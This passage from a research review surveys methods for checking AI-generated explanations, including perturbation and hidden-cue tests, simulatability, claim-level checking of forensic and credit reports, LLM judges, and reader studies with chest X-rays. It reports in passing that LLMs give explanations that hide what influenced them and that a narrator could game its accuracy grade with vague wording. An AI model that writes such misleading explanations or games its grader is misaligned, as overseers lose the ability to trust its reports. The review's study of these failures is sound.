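- **Errors with no identifiable cause.**

Extraction mistakes make the narratives look worse than they are and make comparisons between the designs less precise. When the five LLMs extracted claims from the same 100 starting narratives, their estimates of rank accuracy ranged from about 85% to 92%. He and Martens tried to solve this by having the five LLMs vote. Voting left only one narrative with an error in Claude's best design, but it made several of DeepSeek's results worse because DeepSeek was often right when the other LLMs outvoted it.

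Using the same method to guide the revisions and grade the result is also somewhat circular. If the evaluator misses an error, the narrator doesn't fix it and the final figures don't include it. He and Martens consider such errors rare, based largely on the earlier test with shuffled tables. They also count a value as correct if the narrative doesn't state it. If a narrative states only one of four values and gets it wrong, its value accuracy is 0% under the 2024 formula and 75% under theirs. A narrator could therefore raise its grade by replacing figures with words such as "many".

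*A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader check. An LLM verifier reads the whole explanation and either accepts it or sends it back with a reason. It checks for wrong rankings, omissions and unsupported causal mechanisms, so it should flag "financial distress" in the loan sentence.

Researchers tested three small open LLMs as both writers and verifiers of explanations, and labelled the explanations by hand. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the fewest faulty explanations, 209 out of 940 (22%), compared with 33% for DeepSeek-R1-14B and 41% for Qwen3-30B. Although Qwen had the highest error rate as a writer, it was the best verifier and correctly judged 95% of GPT-OSS's explanations. DeepSeek accepted too many faulty explanations to be useful as a verifier.

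The 95% figure combines two kinds of mistake with different consequences. The published results imply that Qwen accepted about 27 of the 209 faulty explanations and rejected about 18 of the 731 sound ones. About 3.6% of the roughly 740 explanations it accepted were therefore faulty, compared with 22% before the check. At that rate, a lender that sends 10,000 letters would still send about 360 faulty ones. For three of the five datasets, the explanations described which inputs matter to the model overall. Explaining a decision about one applicant involves that person's own values and the direction in which each affected the decision, which may be harder to get right.

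### A perfect match with a flawed table

Checking a text against a SHAP table shows whether the text matches the model only if the table itself does. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues and He and Martens both state that they assume the table is faithful to the model. If SHAP tables put the wrong input first for one applicant in five, the texts could match the tables perfectly and score 100% for accuracy, yet still give those applicants the wrong main reason. A critic or verifier that works from the table cannot correct this, and successful checks may give people more confidence in a bad table.

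The table can also be correct but measure something other than what the reader wants to know. In the invented case, SHAP gives the short time in the job +0.40, which includes half of its interaction with card use. An analyst could instead measure how much each input changes the log-odds when it is the only one known. The short time in the job would then add 0.25 and card use would add 0.20. If savings don't interact with anything, they would still subtract 0.27, which would make them the most important input. "Your time in the job mattered most" is therefore true under SHAP but not under the second measure, although both describe the same model.

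A direct way to avoid this dependence is to change the applicant's data, run the model again and check whether the explanation fits the new output. Researchers mostly use such tests on self-explanations.

### Changing the input to test a self-explanation

A perturbation test changes part of the input and checks whether the effect on the output fits the explanation. Suppose an LLM refuses a loan and gives the applicant's card debt as the reason. A researcher then changes only how long the applicant has held their job, from eight months to eight years, and the LLM approves the loan. Time in the job affected the decision, so the explanation left out an important factor.

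Some researchers insert a word into the text and check whether the explanation mentions it when the answer changes. Others add a hidden cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave LLMs worked examples of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The LLMs then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

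These tests can prove that an explanation is incomplete, but passing them is only weak evidence that it matches the model. An explanation that lists every fact in the file would pass because it omits nothing, but it wouldn't show the applicant which facts mattered most. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) raises several further objections.

Changing one input at a time can miss the effects of combinations. In the invented case, a short time in the job counts for much more when card use is also high, and a test that varied only time in the job would not show this. The changed input may also be unrealistic. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method to breast cancer records, some of the resulting patients were medically inconsistent, and an LLM's answer about a patient who couldn't exist is weak evidence of how it assesses real ones.

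Another problem with hidden-cue tests is that the cues influence newer LLMs less often. When a cue doesn't affect an LLM's answer, researchers can't learn whether its explanation would have disclosed the cue's influence. Mayne and colleagues call this a vanishing signal. Fewer failures could therefore mean that LLMs have become harder to mislead, even if their explanations are no more faithful.

### Predicting what the LLM will do

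Mayne and colleagues measure simulatability instead, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the LLM's answers in similar cases. The test has four steps:

1. An LLM answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another real record that differs from the first in at most two facts.
3. Another LLM, the predictor, sees the original case, the answer and the new case, and predicts the first LLM's answer to the new case. It does this once without the explanation and once with it.
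4. The first LLM answers the new case, which shows whether the predictions were right.

The gain is the predictor's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 percentage points, so Mayne and colleagues divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

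If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The explanation has removed a net 30% of the predictor's errors. A negative gain means the explanation made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, including models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Averaged over five predictors, self-explanations raised accuracy for every LLM, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gains were 11.0% to 36.5%.

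This is good evidence that self-explanations contain information about how an LLM decides. But the effect is modest, since even the best explanations left almost two thirds of the errors in place. Randomness in the LLMs' answers accounts for some of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that always picked the LLM's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 78%, compared with 36% with the explanations. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91% and 35%.

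The average gain includes explanations that did harm. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the LLM, all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. In one example, GPT-5.2 chose not to steer a car away from four men and into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to steer.

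In the income dataset, the LLMs' explanations were more often misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, while differences in race, sex or age had little effect. These results don't support the expectation that LLMs are least faithful about characteristics such as race and sex, where they have a reason to hide what influenced them. For breast cancer, explanations were most often misleading when the cases differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The degree of malignancy influenced the LLMs' answers more, but differences in it did not make misleading explanations more common.

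### Whether the explanation reflects self-knowledge

An explanation could help a predictor without describing what happened inside the LLM. For example, a sensible account of why short job tenure is risky might help predict the answers of any LLM that has learned the usual ideas about lending. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with an explanation from an LLM of a different family that had given the same answer.

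| Model family | Normalised gain from own explanation | Normalised gain from another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The LLMs' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that LLMs have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. They found the advantage even in Gemma 3, the only family in the comparison that doesn't write out its reasoning before answering, so access to that written reasoning can't explain the whole advantage.

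The table also shows that explanations from outsiders provided about 90% of the benefit, so most of what helps the predictor seems to be knowledge that LLMs share about which facts usually matter. This may not be a concern when the goal is only to predict an LLM's next decision, but it matters more when investigating an unusual decision, because shared knowledge is least useful when an LLM has departed from the usual pattern.

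The test has other limits. The observers were LLMs, and people might learn more or less from the same text. The questions had only two possible answers and used short, structured records, whereas a real medical file contains pages of notes. Mayne and colleagues also acknowledge that an average gain doesn't guarantee that any particular explanation is faithful.

### Asking an LLM what would change its answer

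An applicant who is refused a loan often wants to know what would have led to approval. An LLM can give a self-generated counterfactual, such as "I would have approved the loan if you had been in your job for two years." Researchers can check this statement by making that change in the application and having the LLM decide again. The statement is valid if the decision changes, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough.

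*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), an earlier paper that Mayne also led, found that LLMs struggle to do both. When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the LLMs usually changed the input so much that a different answer was almost inevitable. An applicant learns little from hearing that ten years in the job, no debts and twice the income would have been enough. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the answer, the LLMs usually changed too little to alter it. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), by Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, also found that LLMs' later predictions often contradicted their own counterfactuals.

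These failures are compatible with the positive results on simulatability because the tasks differ. An explanation can often help a predictor just by identifying which facts matter and whether each counts for or against the outcome. To produce a minimal counterfactual, the LLM must also estimate accurately how much each fact counts and how close the case is to the limit. An LLM may correctly report that a short time in the job counted against an applicant but be unable to predict whether two years would have been enough.

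The second kind of error does more harm to an applicant, who might stay in a job for another 16 months and be refused again. It is also one of the easiest to prevent. Before sending the letter, a lender can change the eight months to two years, rerun the application and check whether the decision changes.

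## Checking each claim in a report against the evidence

Claim-level checking directly tests whether evidence supports what a report says. A person or an LLM splits the report into single factual claims, links each claim to a piece of evidence, and labels the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. Comparing an explanation with the model can't establish whether the applicant in the invented loan case is in financial distress, because that depends on the applicant's finances.

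### Splitting a sentence into claims

*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as one indivisible fact about a thing or about the relationship between things. A checker must be able to verify it and to understand it without the surrounding sentences. These requirements can conflict. A checker who reads "They moved in March" can't tell who moved. Changing it to "The applicant, who has high card use, moved in March" identifies the person but adds a second fact, so if a checker marks the claim wrong, readers can't tell which fact is wrong. *Molecular Facts* (2024) compared two automatic ways of adding context. By the researchers' own count, the simpler one added unnecessary facts to 9.6% of claims and the more careful one to 1.7%.

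The overreaching loan sentence ("Unstable employment and mounting card debt point to financial distress, making default likely") contains six claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The short time in the job raised the score | Attribution of +0.40 | Supported |
| High card use raised the score | Attribution of +0.35 | Supported |
| The applicant's employment is unstable | Eight months in the current job | Unsupported |
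| The card debt is growing | One reading of card use | Unsupported |
| The applicant is in financial distress | None | Unsupported |
| Default is likely | A score of 18% | Unsupported, or contradicted if "likely" means above 50% |

The evidence supports two of the six claims, but that fraction depends on how the checker splits the sentence. The sentence only implies the two supported claims, so a checker who counted only what it states outright would find none of four supported. Another checker might add "distress makes default more likely" as a seventh claim. Scores are comparable between reports only when checkers split them by the same rules.

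### Whether an unsupported claim is an error

An unsupported claim may still be true. *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), a study of LLMs that check biomedical claims, warns of two mistakes. An LLM that accepts any text on the same topic as support will label too many claims supported, and one that treats missing evidence as counter-evidence will label too many contradicted. For example, a bank statement showing high card use is on the same topic as a claim that card debt is growing, but it doesn't support the claim because a single figure can't show growth.

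*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) checks clinical answers against quotations from guidelines. It separates claims that overstate a point in the source from claims that add a point the source doesn't mention. In the loan sentence, "unstable employment" overstates the eight months, while "financial distress" is an addition. An editor can tone down the first to match the file but has to delete the second or find evidence for it.

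Studies also disagree about what counts as an error. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) doesn't count a claim as an error if its checker can't tell from the available documents whether the claim is true. By that rule, the loan sentence contains at most one error, the word "likely", but it contains four if unsupported claims count. The lenient rule makes sense when the checker may lack a document that the writer had, but less so for a credit memo, whose writer should have evidence in the file for every statement.

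Several pieces of evidence for a claim may all come from one source. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that LLMs checking medical claims gave too much credit to evidence that came from the same trial. Similarly, a job start date may appear on an application form, in a broker's note and in an earlier memo, although in all three it came from the applicant.

### A study of phone-forensic reports

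In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) checked whole reports on Android phone data claim by claim. Their first case used a public Android 13 dataset. After software had extracted the data and people had reviewed it, the LLMs received 2,192 records. The researchers also listed 27 facts that a report should include, but didn't show the LLMs this list.

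The second case used an old LG phone that belonged to one of the researchers. The LLMs received 65 records, mostly technical, and the researchers had decided that none of them justified a reportable finding. They designed this case as a stress test, since a correct report would contain no findings.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-235B each wrote one report per case. The researchers prompted them to use only the supplied evidence, cite it, avoid unsupported interpretation and say when the evidence was insufficient. The researchers then split the six reports into 612 claims, excluded 17 that had no factual content, and labelled the other 595 by comparing them with the reviewed evidence. For example, a call record could support the claim that an account placed a call at 9:14, but not that the suspect did. As Das and colleagues point out, files, timestamps and identifiers don't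 by themselves establish who used a phone or what that person intended.

| Case and LLM | Factual claims | Supported | Unsupported | Contradicted | Overstated or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data, Gemini | 203 | 156 (77%) | 43 | 3 | 1 |
| Public data, Llama | 142 | 85 (60%) | 56 | 0 | 1 |
| Public data, Qwen | 202 | 175 (87%) | 26 | 0 | 1 |
| LG phone, Gemini | 20 | 4 (20%) | 15 | 0 | 1 |
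| LG phone, Llama | 3 | 0 (0%) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| LG phone, Qwen | 25 | 4 (16%) | 20 | 1 | 0 |

Overall, the evidence supported 71% of the claims, and 28% were unsupported or contradicted. Every report contained unsupported claims despite the prompt. Only four claims contradicted the evidence, so when the LLMs made errors, they mostly went beyond what the records established and rarely misreported a record. Few claims were overstated, perhaps because splitting a sentence into claims tends to turn an overstatement into one supported claim and one unsupported one.

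On the LG phone, 81% of the factual claims were unsupported or contradicted. This rate is high partly by design, because almost any finding was bound to count as unsupported. Percentages can also be misleading. None of Llama's three factual claims were supported, which was the worst percentage in this case, but it arguably wrote the best report. Most of its text had no factual content, and it made only three unsupported claims, compared with 15 for Gemini and 20 for Qwen.

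All three LLMs included all 27 required facts in their reports on the public data, but their citations were much less reliable. Gemini gave 168 valid citations out of the 189 required, Qwen gave 145 out of 189, and Llama gave none out of 135. The invalid citations include both wrong identifiers for real records and references to records that don't exist. Llama's zero could therefore be mainly a formatting fault, but an investigator still couldn't use its citations to trace any of the facts.

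The numbers of required citations, 189 and 135, are both multiples of 27, which suggests that each report repeats the same five or seven statements for each of the 27 facts. If so, one recurring error could produce 27 unsupported claims, and the 547 claims about the public data amount to far fewer than 547 independent tests.

Three of the researchers labelled the claims themselves. Their first and second assessments agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, or 81%, compared with about 55% expected from random labelling in the final proportions. The researchers settled the other 118 claims by rechecking the evidence with the competing labels hidden. That is a large number of disagreements relative to the 171 claims the study finally faulted, so other labellers might have reached noticeably different rates.

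The study covers two phones, with one report from each LLM per phone, so it doesn't show how much an LLM's reports would vary between attempts. None of the three LLMs was among the strongest available in 2026. Das and colleagues didn't measure how long the checking took, which a laboratory would need to know before deciding whether a generated draft saves work.

### Checking whether the named region was altered

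Image forensics allows a stricter test, because researchers who make a fake image can record which parts they altered. *FORGE* (Kundu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that judges whether an image is real and explains why, for instance by pointing to asymmetric eyes. Labels in its set of altered faces show whether the eyes, nose, mouth, eyebrows and skin are authentic.

GPT-4o turned each explanation into a list of claims, giving the region, the supposed fault and whether the explanation called the region altered. On a test sample, 96.4% of the claims it extracted matched those of experts, and it found 94.1% of the experts' claims. The researchers then compared the claims with the labels to calculate three rates:

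- the region hallucination rate, the share of explanations that call at least one authentic region altered
- the attribute hallucination rate, the share of specific faults that the labels don't support
- forensic precision, the share of specific faults named in fake images that match the labels

| System, on altered faces | Region hallucination | Attribute hallucination | Forensic precision |
|---|---|---|---|
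| PaliGemma2, not trained for the task | 64.3% | 71.2% | 18.4% |
| BLIP-TI | 41.2% | 45.6% | 48.7% |
| FakeShield | 36.4% | 40.2% | 53.6% |
| PaliGemma2, trained on fakes | 28.9% | 31.5% | 67.8% |
| FORGE | 12.7% | 14.3% | 84.6% |

FakeShield classified about 91% of these images correctly, yet more than a third of its explanations identified an unaltered region as altered. Readers therefore can't assume that a tool's explanations are right because its verdicts usually are. FORGE did better, mainly because it adds a second image network that preserves detail in small patches, but about one in eight of its explanations still contained this error.

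Kundu and colleagues call this a test of faithfulness, but the labels describe the image, so it tests whether the evidence supports the explanation. FORGE could correctly say that the eyes were altered because fakes often have altered eyes, while its verdict depended on something else. The rates also don't count omissions. An explanation that names one of three altered regions gets a perfect score, and "the image looks off" contains no specific claim that could be wrong. An investigator with a suspect photograph has no such labels and has to examine the eyes to check the claim.

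### What an LLM judge's grade measures

Since checking by hand is slow, researchers often use an LLM judge to label claims or grade the whole text. The results can depend heavily on the choice of checker. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) ran two checkers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, which generates answers from Reddit comments. MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, while an LLM judge found 11.0%. The two agreed on rejecting only 8.7% of the claims, and at least one rejected 31.1%. The study treats neither as authoritative. Both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in finance, so comparisons between subjects may be more reliable than the rates.

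*From XAI to Stories* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examined what raises a judge's grade for a whole text. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3-8B explained forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Some prompts included SHAP attributions, and others included attributions from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the forecasting model's behaviour near the case. A third group of prompts contained the forecast, the input values and the forecasting model's typical errors, but no attributions.

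GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 judged 660 explanations from 1 to 5. Each grade was an average weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each mark:

grade = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

A judge that assigns a 60% probability to a grade of 5 and 40% to a grade of 4 produces a grade of 4.6. The table shows the averages for the three machine-learning models.

| Attributions in the prompt | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness | Average |
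|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.53 | 4.32 | 3.97 | 4.30 | 4.28 |
| LIME | 4.57 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 4.31 | 4.28 |
| None | 4.49 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 4.38 | 4.24 |

Attributions had a statistically significant effect only on grades for relevance to experts, where they accounted for about 2% of the variation. The choice of LLM accounted for about 50%.

In the credit study by Geng and colleagues, LLMs without attributions named the main inputs about as well as random picks would. Yet Lukassen and colleagues' judges gave explanations written without attributions 4.49 out of 5 for accuracy, partly because the judges were instructed to assess only information that the LLM had received and not to penalise an explanation for missing information. If the LLM guessed the wrong main driver, its explanation could still score well, since nothing in the prompt contradicted the guess. A high grade therefore suggests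 that an explanation reads well and agrees with its prompt, but not that its reasons match the model.

More charitably, guesses may often have been right, since electricity use follows the season and recent weeks, and some texts may have described the inputs without claiming to know which one mattered. The grades can't distinguish these possibilities. Another limitation is that all 660 explanations were about the same three weeks.

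Another result suggests that the judges rewarded explanations that were easy to follow. The fourth forecasting model, SARIMAX, is a traditional statistical formula, and its prompts included all its coefficients. These were the only prompts that described how the model itself worked, but the resulting explanations had the lowest average grade, 4.10, compared with 4.39 for explanations of XGBoost without attributions. Lukassen and colleagues suggest that coefficients may be harder to put into plain language.

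LLM judges can also favour text from their own model family. DeepSeek-R1's explanations averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and Llama's 3.90. The judges included DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4, GPT-4o's predecessor, but no Llama model. Llama was also by far the smallest of the three models, so the ranking may well be right even if this bias exaggerated the gaps.

Plausible explanations can mislead judges without changing their overall accuracy much. In the study by Cai and colleagues, explanations made the judges accept more right answers and more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, from 58.3%. When a plausible explanation was added, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had previously called definitely incorrect. Warning the judges gave little consistent protection. Anyone who relies on a judge therefore needs to know how often it catches wrong answers,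 as well as its overall accuracy.

### Comparing judges with people

Kundu and colleagues had three graduate students and GPT-4o grade the same explanations of 300 images. The students had first trained for 90 minutes with a forensics expert. The correlation between the students' grades and GPT-4o's was 0.83 for whether the explanation described what was in the image, 0.79 for how specific it was and 0.76 for how useful it would be to an investigator, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

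These figures probably overstate the judge's reliability. GPT-4o saw a reference explanation that identified the altered regions, which it wouldn't have in a real case. The students were not forensic examiners. The systems also differed so much in quality, with average human grades from 1.7 to 4.2 on the altered faces, that a judge would achieve a high correlation even if it could only tell a bad system from a good one.

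*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) found that raters' expertise can change the result. Nine AI experts and 11 lay people rated template answers and GPT model answers about loan and diabetes predictions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Experts: template | Experts: LLM | Lay people: template | Lay people: LLM |
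|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility, all answers | 3.74 | 4.49 | 3.29 | 4.26 |
| Correctness, all answers | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| Correctness, SHAP answers | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

Experts and lay people both found the LLM's answers more plausible, but the experts found them less correct, especially when the answers explained SHAP attributions. The system had reversed the direction of some charts to make them easier for lay people, and the LLM sometimes misread which inputs helped the applicant or patient. Lay people's correctness ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of answer.

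The experts rated only five LLM answers about SHAP, and they agreed poorly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.02 for correctness overall and 0.30 for the SHAP answers. Still, their score of 2.35 is far below the 4.53 for accuracy that Lukassen and colleagues' judges gave to explanations based on SHAP. The texts and LLMs were different, so this doesn't prove that the judges were too generous. To test that, researchers would have to give judges and experts the same explanations, including some with reversed directions.

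### What a fully supported report can still get wrong

"Your short time in the job and high card use raised your score" would pass a claim check because both of its claims are supported, although it leaves out the savings. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines a half-truth as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would change its meaning. Its example is a claim that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, which leaves out that the government would provide them. An LLM can produce the same effect unintentionally when its prompt lacks the detail.

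Das and colleagues' list of 27 required facts is one remedy, since it lets a checker look for omissions. A lender could likewise require every explanation to mention the largest input on each side. But someone has to write such a list, and it covers only the facts they thought of.

In a sample explanation from Lukassen and colleagues, the forecast is 175.44 kilowatt-hours, 23.44 above the base value of 152.00, but the five attributions in the sample prompt add up to only 5.35. The other 18.09 presumably comes from inputs that the prompt doesn't list, such as electricity use four to seven weeks earlier. According to the explanation, last week's use is the strongest factor, adding about 12. A checker would accept that figure because it matches the prompt, but the reader doesn't learn that the listed inputs account for less than a quarter of the increase.

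Claim checking also does not account for emphasis. A credit memo could spend three sentences on the applicant's recent move and only half a sentence on their savings, which affected the score more. Splitting the memo into claims gives each one equal weight. Comparing the memo's order of importance with the attribution table may catch this, but forensic and medical reports often have no such table.

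Readers may draw a conclusion that no single claim in a report states. Suppose a report reads, "The phone connected to the mast nearest the shop at 9:12. The shop's alarm went off at 9:14." Records may support both sentences, yet many readers will conclude that the phone's owner broke in. A checker won't list that conclusion because the report doesn't assert it. Splitting the report into separate claims also removes the suggestion, which comes from placing the two sentences together.

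*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) starts from the conclusions instead. An LLM extracts a report's main conclusions, typically three to seven, keeping the report's strength of wording. It then collects evidence for each conclusion, while a separate process collects evidence against it. This could expose a conclusion that is too strong even when every supporting fact is correct, but only if the report states it. The two sentences about the phone leave their conclusion unstated, so a laboratory could ask a few people to read the draft and write down what they think happened, then check their answers against the evidence as if the report had made those claims.

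## What written explanations do to readers' decisions

The checks described so far don't measure how a credit memo affects a loan officer's decision. A memo may pass them all and still lead the officer to refuse the wrong applicant, or it may contain many unsupported claims that do no harm because the officer ignores them. Researchers measure the effect of written explanations by giving people cases with a model's output, adding an explanation to some of the cases, and counting how many decisions are right with and without it.

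### Why average accuracy can hide harm

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without considering whether it fits the patient's symptoms. A doctor could avoid this error completely by rejecting every AI diagnosis, so a useful measure also has to count how often readers accept outputs that are right. Discernment does both:

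discernment = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted

Someone who accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin has a discernment of zero. Someone who accepts every correct output and no incorrect ones has a discernment of 100 percentage points.

In an invented experiment, a model answers 100 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right in 70. A reader who rejects a wrong output gets the case right, because only one other answer is possible. The numbers are averages over many readers, so some end in a half.

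| | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90% (63 of 70) | 95% (66.5 of 70) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 50% (15 of 30) | 65% (19.5 of 30) |
| Correct decisions | 78 | 77 |
| Discernment | 40 points | 30 points |

A researcher who compared only the 78 with the 77 would conclude that the text makes almost no difference. Yet readers who see the text accept 30% more of the model's errors. The harm nearly disappears from the average because right outputs outnumber wrong ones. If p is the share of outputs that are right,

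change in accuracy = p × (rise in acceptance of right outputs) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong outputs)

In the example, this is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 15, or −1 point. If the text had raised acceptance of right outputs by 7 points instead of 5, accuracy would have risen slightly, to 78.4%, but readers would still have accepted 19.5 errors.

Readers can become more accurate just by becoming more compliant. Suppose an explanation makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept a model's answer, whether it is right or wrong. Their discernment stays the same, but their accuracy rises by 4 points because the model is usually right.

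*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a pre-registered experiment in which 240 people recruited online judged used-car prices with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised accuracy, but they also made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right, so the gain may have come from following a usually correct AI more often. Some participants could also see the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the technical specifications. They followed its advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had picked the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

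The value of such a gain depends on why a person is in the process. If a lender only wants more correct decisions on average, it may not matter that loan officers now follow the model more readily. But if the officers are there to catch the model's mistakes, the explanations have made them worse at their job. It also matters how much harm each kind of error does. A hospital might accept several unnecessary follow-up scans to avoid one missed pneumonia, but these errors are all weighted equally in an accuracy figure.

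### An experiment with chest X-rays

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed test with medical readers. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mainly in the United Kingdom and Romania, who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant rated it "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

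Every participant went through four conditions, with 20 X-rays in each:

- the AI's suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that mattered most to the classifier
- the suggestion with a written explanation
- the suggestion with both

The same classifier made all the suggestions, although the participants believed they were working with four different AI models. The researchers chose the cases so that the classifier was right 70% of the time in each condition. The text came from the kind of generator described earlier, which learns to imitate radiologists' reports. Such generators are an older technology than the LLMs that now draft reports, so the effects may not be the same size with LLMs.

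Three radiologists decided which suggestions were right and rated the clinical content of each explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation for a wrong suggestion could still get a high rating by pointing out real features of the image that would matter if the patient had the suggested condition. Kayser and colleagues distinguish this rating from both faithfulness and plausibility. The rating is closer to evidential support but less demanding, because a feature can be real and relevant without making the diagnosis likely, as with the fever and cough in the earlier pneumonia example.

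Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the AI was wrong, however, the accuracy of people who saw only text was 6.2 percentage points lower than with saliency maps and 7.3 points lower than with text and maps together. Since the AI was wrong in 30% of cases, a fall of 7.3 points in those cases lowers overall accuracy by only 2.2 points, and a gain of about 3 points in the other 70% is enough to offset it. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when they had text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types.

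The researchers then split the cases by whether the suggestion was right and whether the explanation was rated in the top or bottom half.

| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Researchers' name | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Poor | Revealing | The poor explanation could expose the error |
| Wrong | Good | Misleading | With text, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation |
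| Right | Poor | Confusing | Accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with maps, and 5.7 points higher than with both |
| Right | Good | Convincing | People who accepted a finding were most likely to call it "definitely present" |

In one "revealing" case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and the poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake. But highly rated explanations led participants to agree with the AI in a "misleading" case, where it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs.

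Text explanations did well in the "confusing" cases because participants were more willing to accept a poor text explanation than a poor map, and the suggestion happened to be right. The same willingness is a problem when the suggestion is wrong, because a poor explanation is then one of the few warnings a reader gets.

Text worked better alongside a map. In the "revealing" and "convincing" cases combined, accuracy with both was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 7.1 points higher than with text alone and 4.5 points higher than with maps alone. In the other two kinds of case, accuracy was 4.9 points lower with maps alone than with no explanation, and 3.9 points lower with both, though the second difference fell just short of significance. A hospital can't show explanations only where they help, because it would first have to know which suggestions were wrong.

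Participants' preferences did not match these results. In a survey at the end, 78% ranked the text-only model first or second, and 48% ranked the model without explanations last. Text also scored highest on all five qualities in the survey. On average, participants estimated that the model with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although both used the same classifier. They spent longer on each X-ray when they had text (43 seconds instead of 36), so the extra agreement doesn't seem to come from skipping the image to save time.

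Kayser and colleagues registered their study before collecting the data, so the main comparisons of accuracy are confirmatory. The findings on time and perceived usefulness are exploratory; they can suggest ideas but need a separate test. The confirmatory results also have weaknesses. The AI was wrong on only 24 of the 80 X-rays, and only some of those had good explanations. The radiologists agreed moderately about the selected cases, at 0.45 to 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some effects lost significance after a correction for the number of comparisons. The only one the researchers single out as surviving is the benefit of combining text and maps in the "revealing" and "convincing" cases.

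The significant falls across all wrong suggestions are relative to other explanations. Compared with no explanation, the harm that Kayser and colleagues report for text is the 10.1 points in the "misleading" cases. The experiment is therefore good evidence that text alone is a poor choice of explanation for catching errors, but weaker evidence that it is worse than no explanation.

### Neutral and persuasive text from GPT-4o

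*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM-written explanations on lay readers. From a short table of facts about a person, GPT-4o predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. It then explained its own prediction (a self-explanation). Its predictions were correct in 67% to 69% of the student cases and 72% to 76% of the income cases.

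The researchers recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40, one for each combination of the two tasks and four conditions. Participants saw the prediction alone, or with a neutral, a mildly persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. The explanations were of similar length and all defended the prediction GPT-4o had really made, which matters because length, confidence and deceptive content can all change what people believe.

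Marusich and colleagues preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive text would lower accuracy, increase reliance (the share of predictions that people followed) and weaken the link between people's confidence and how often they were right.

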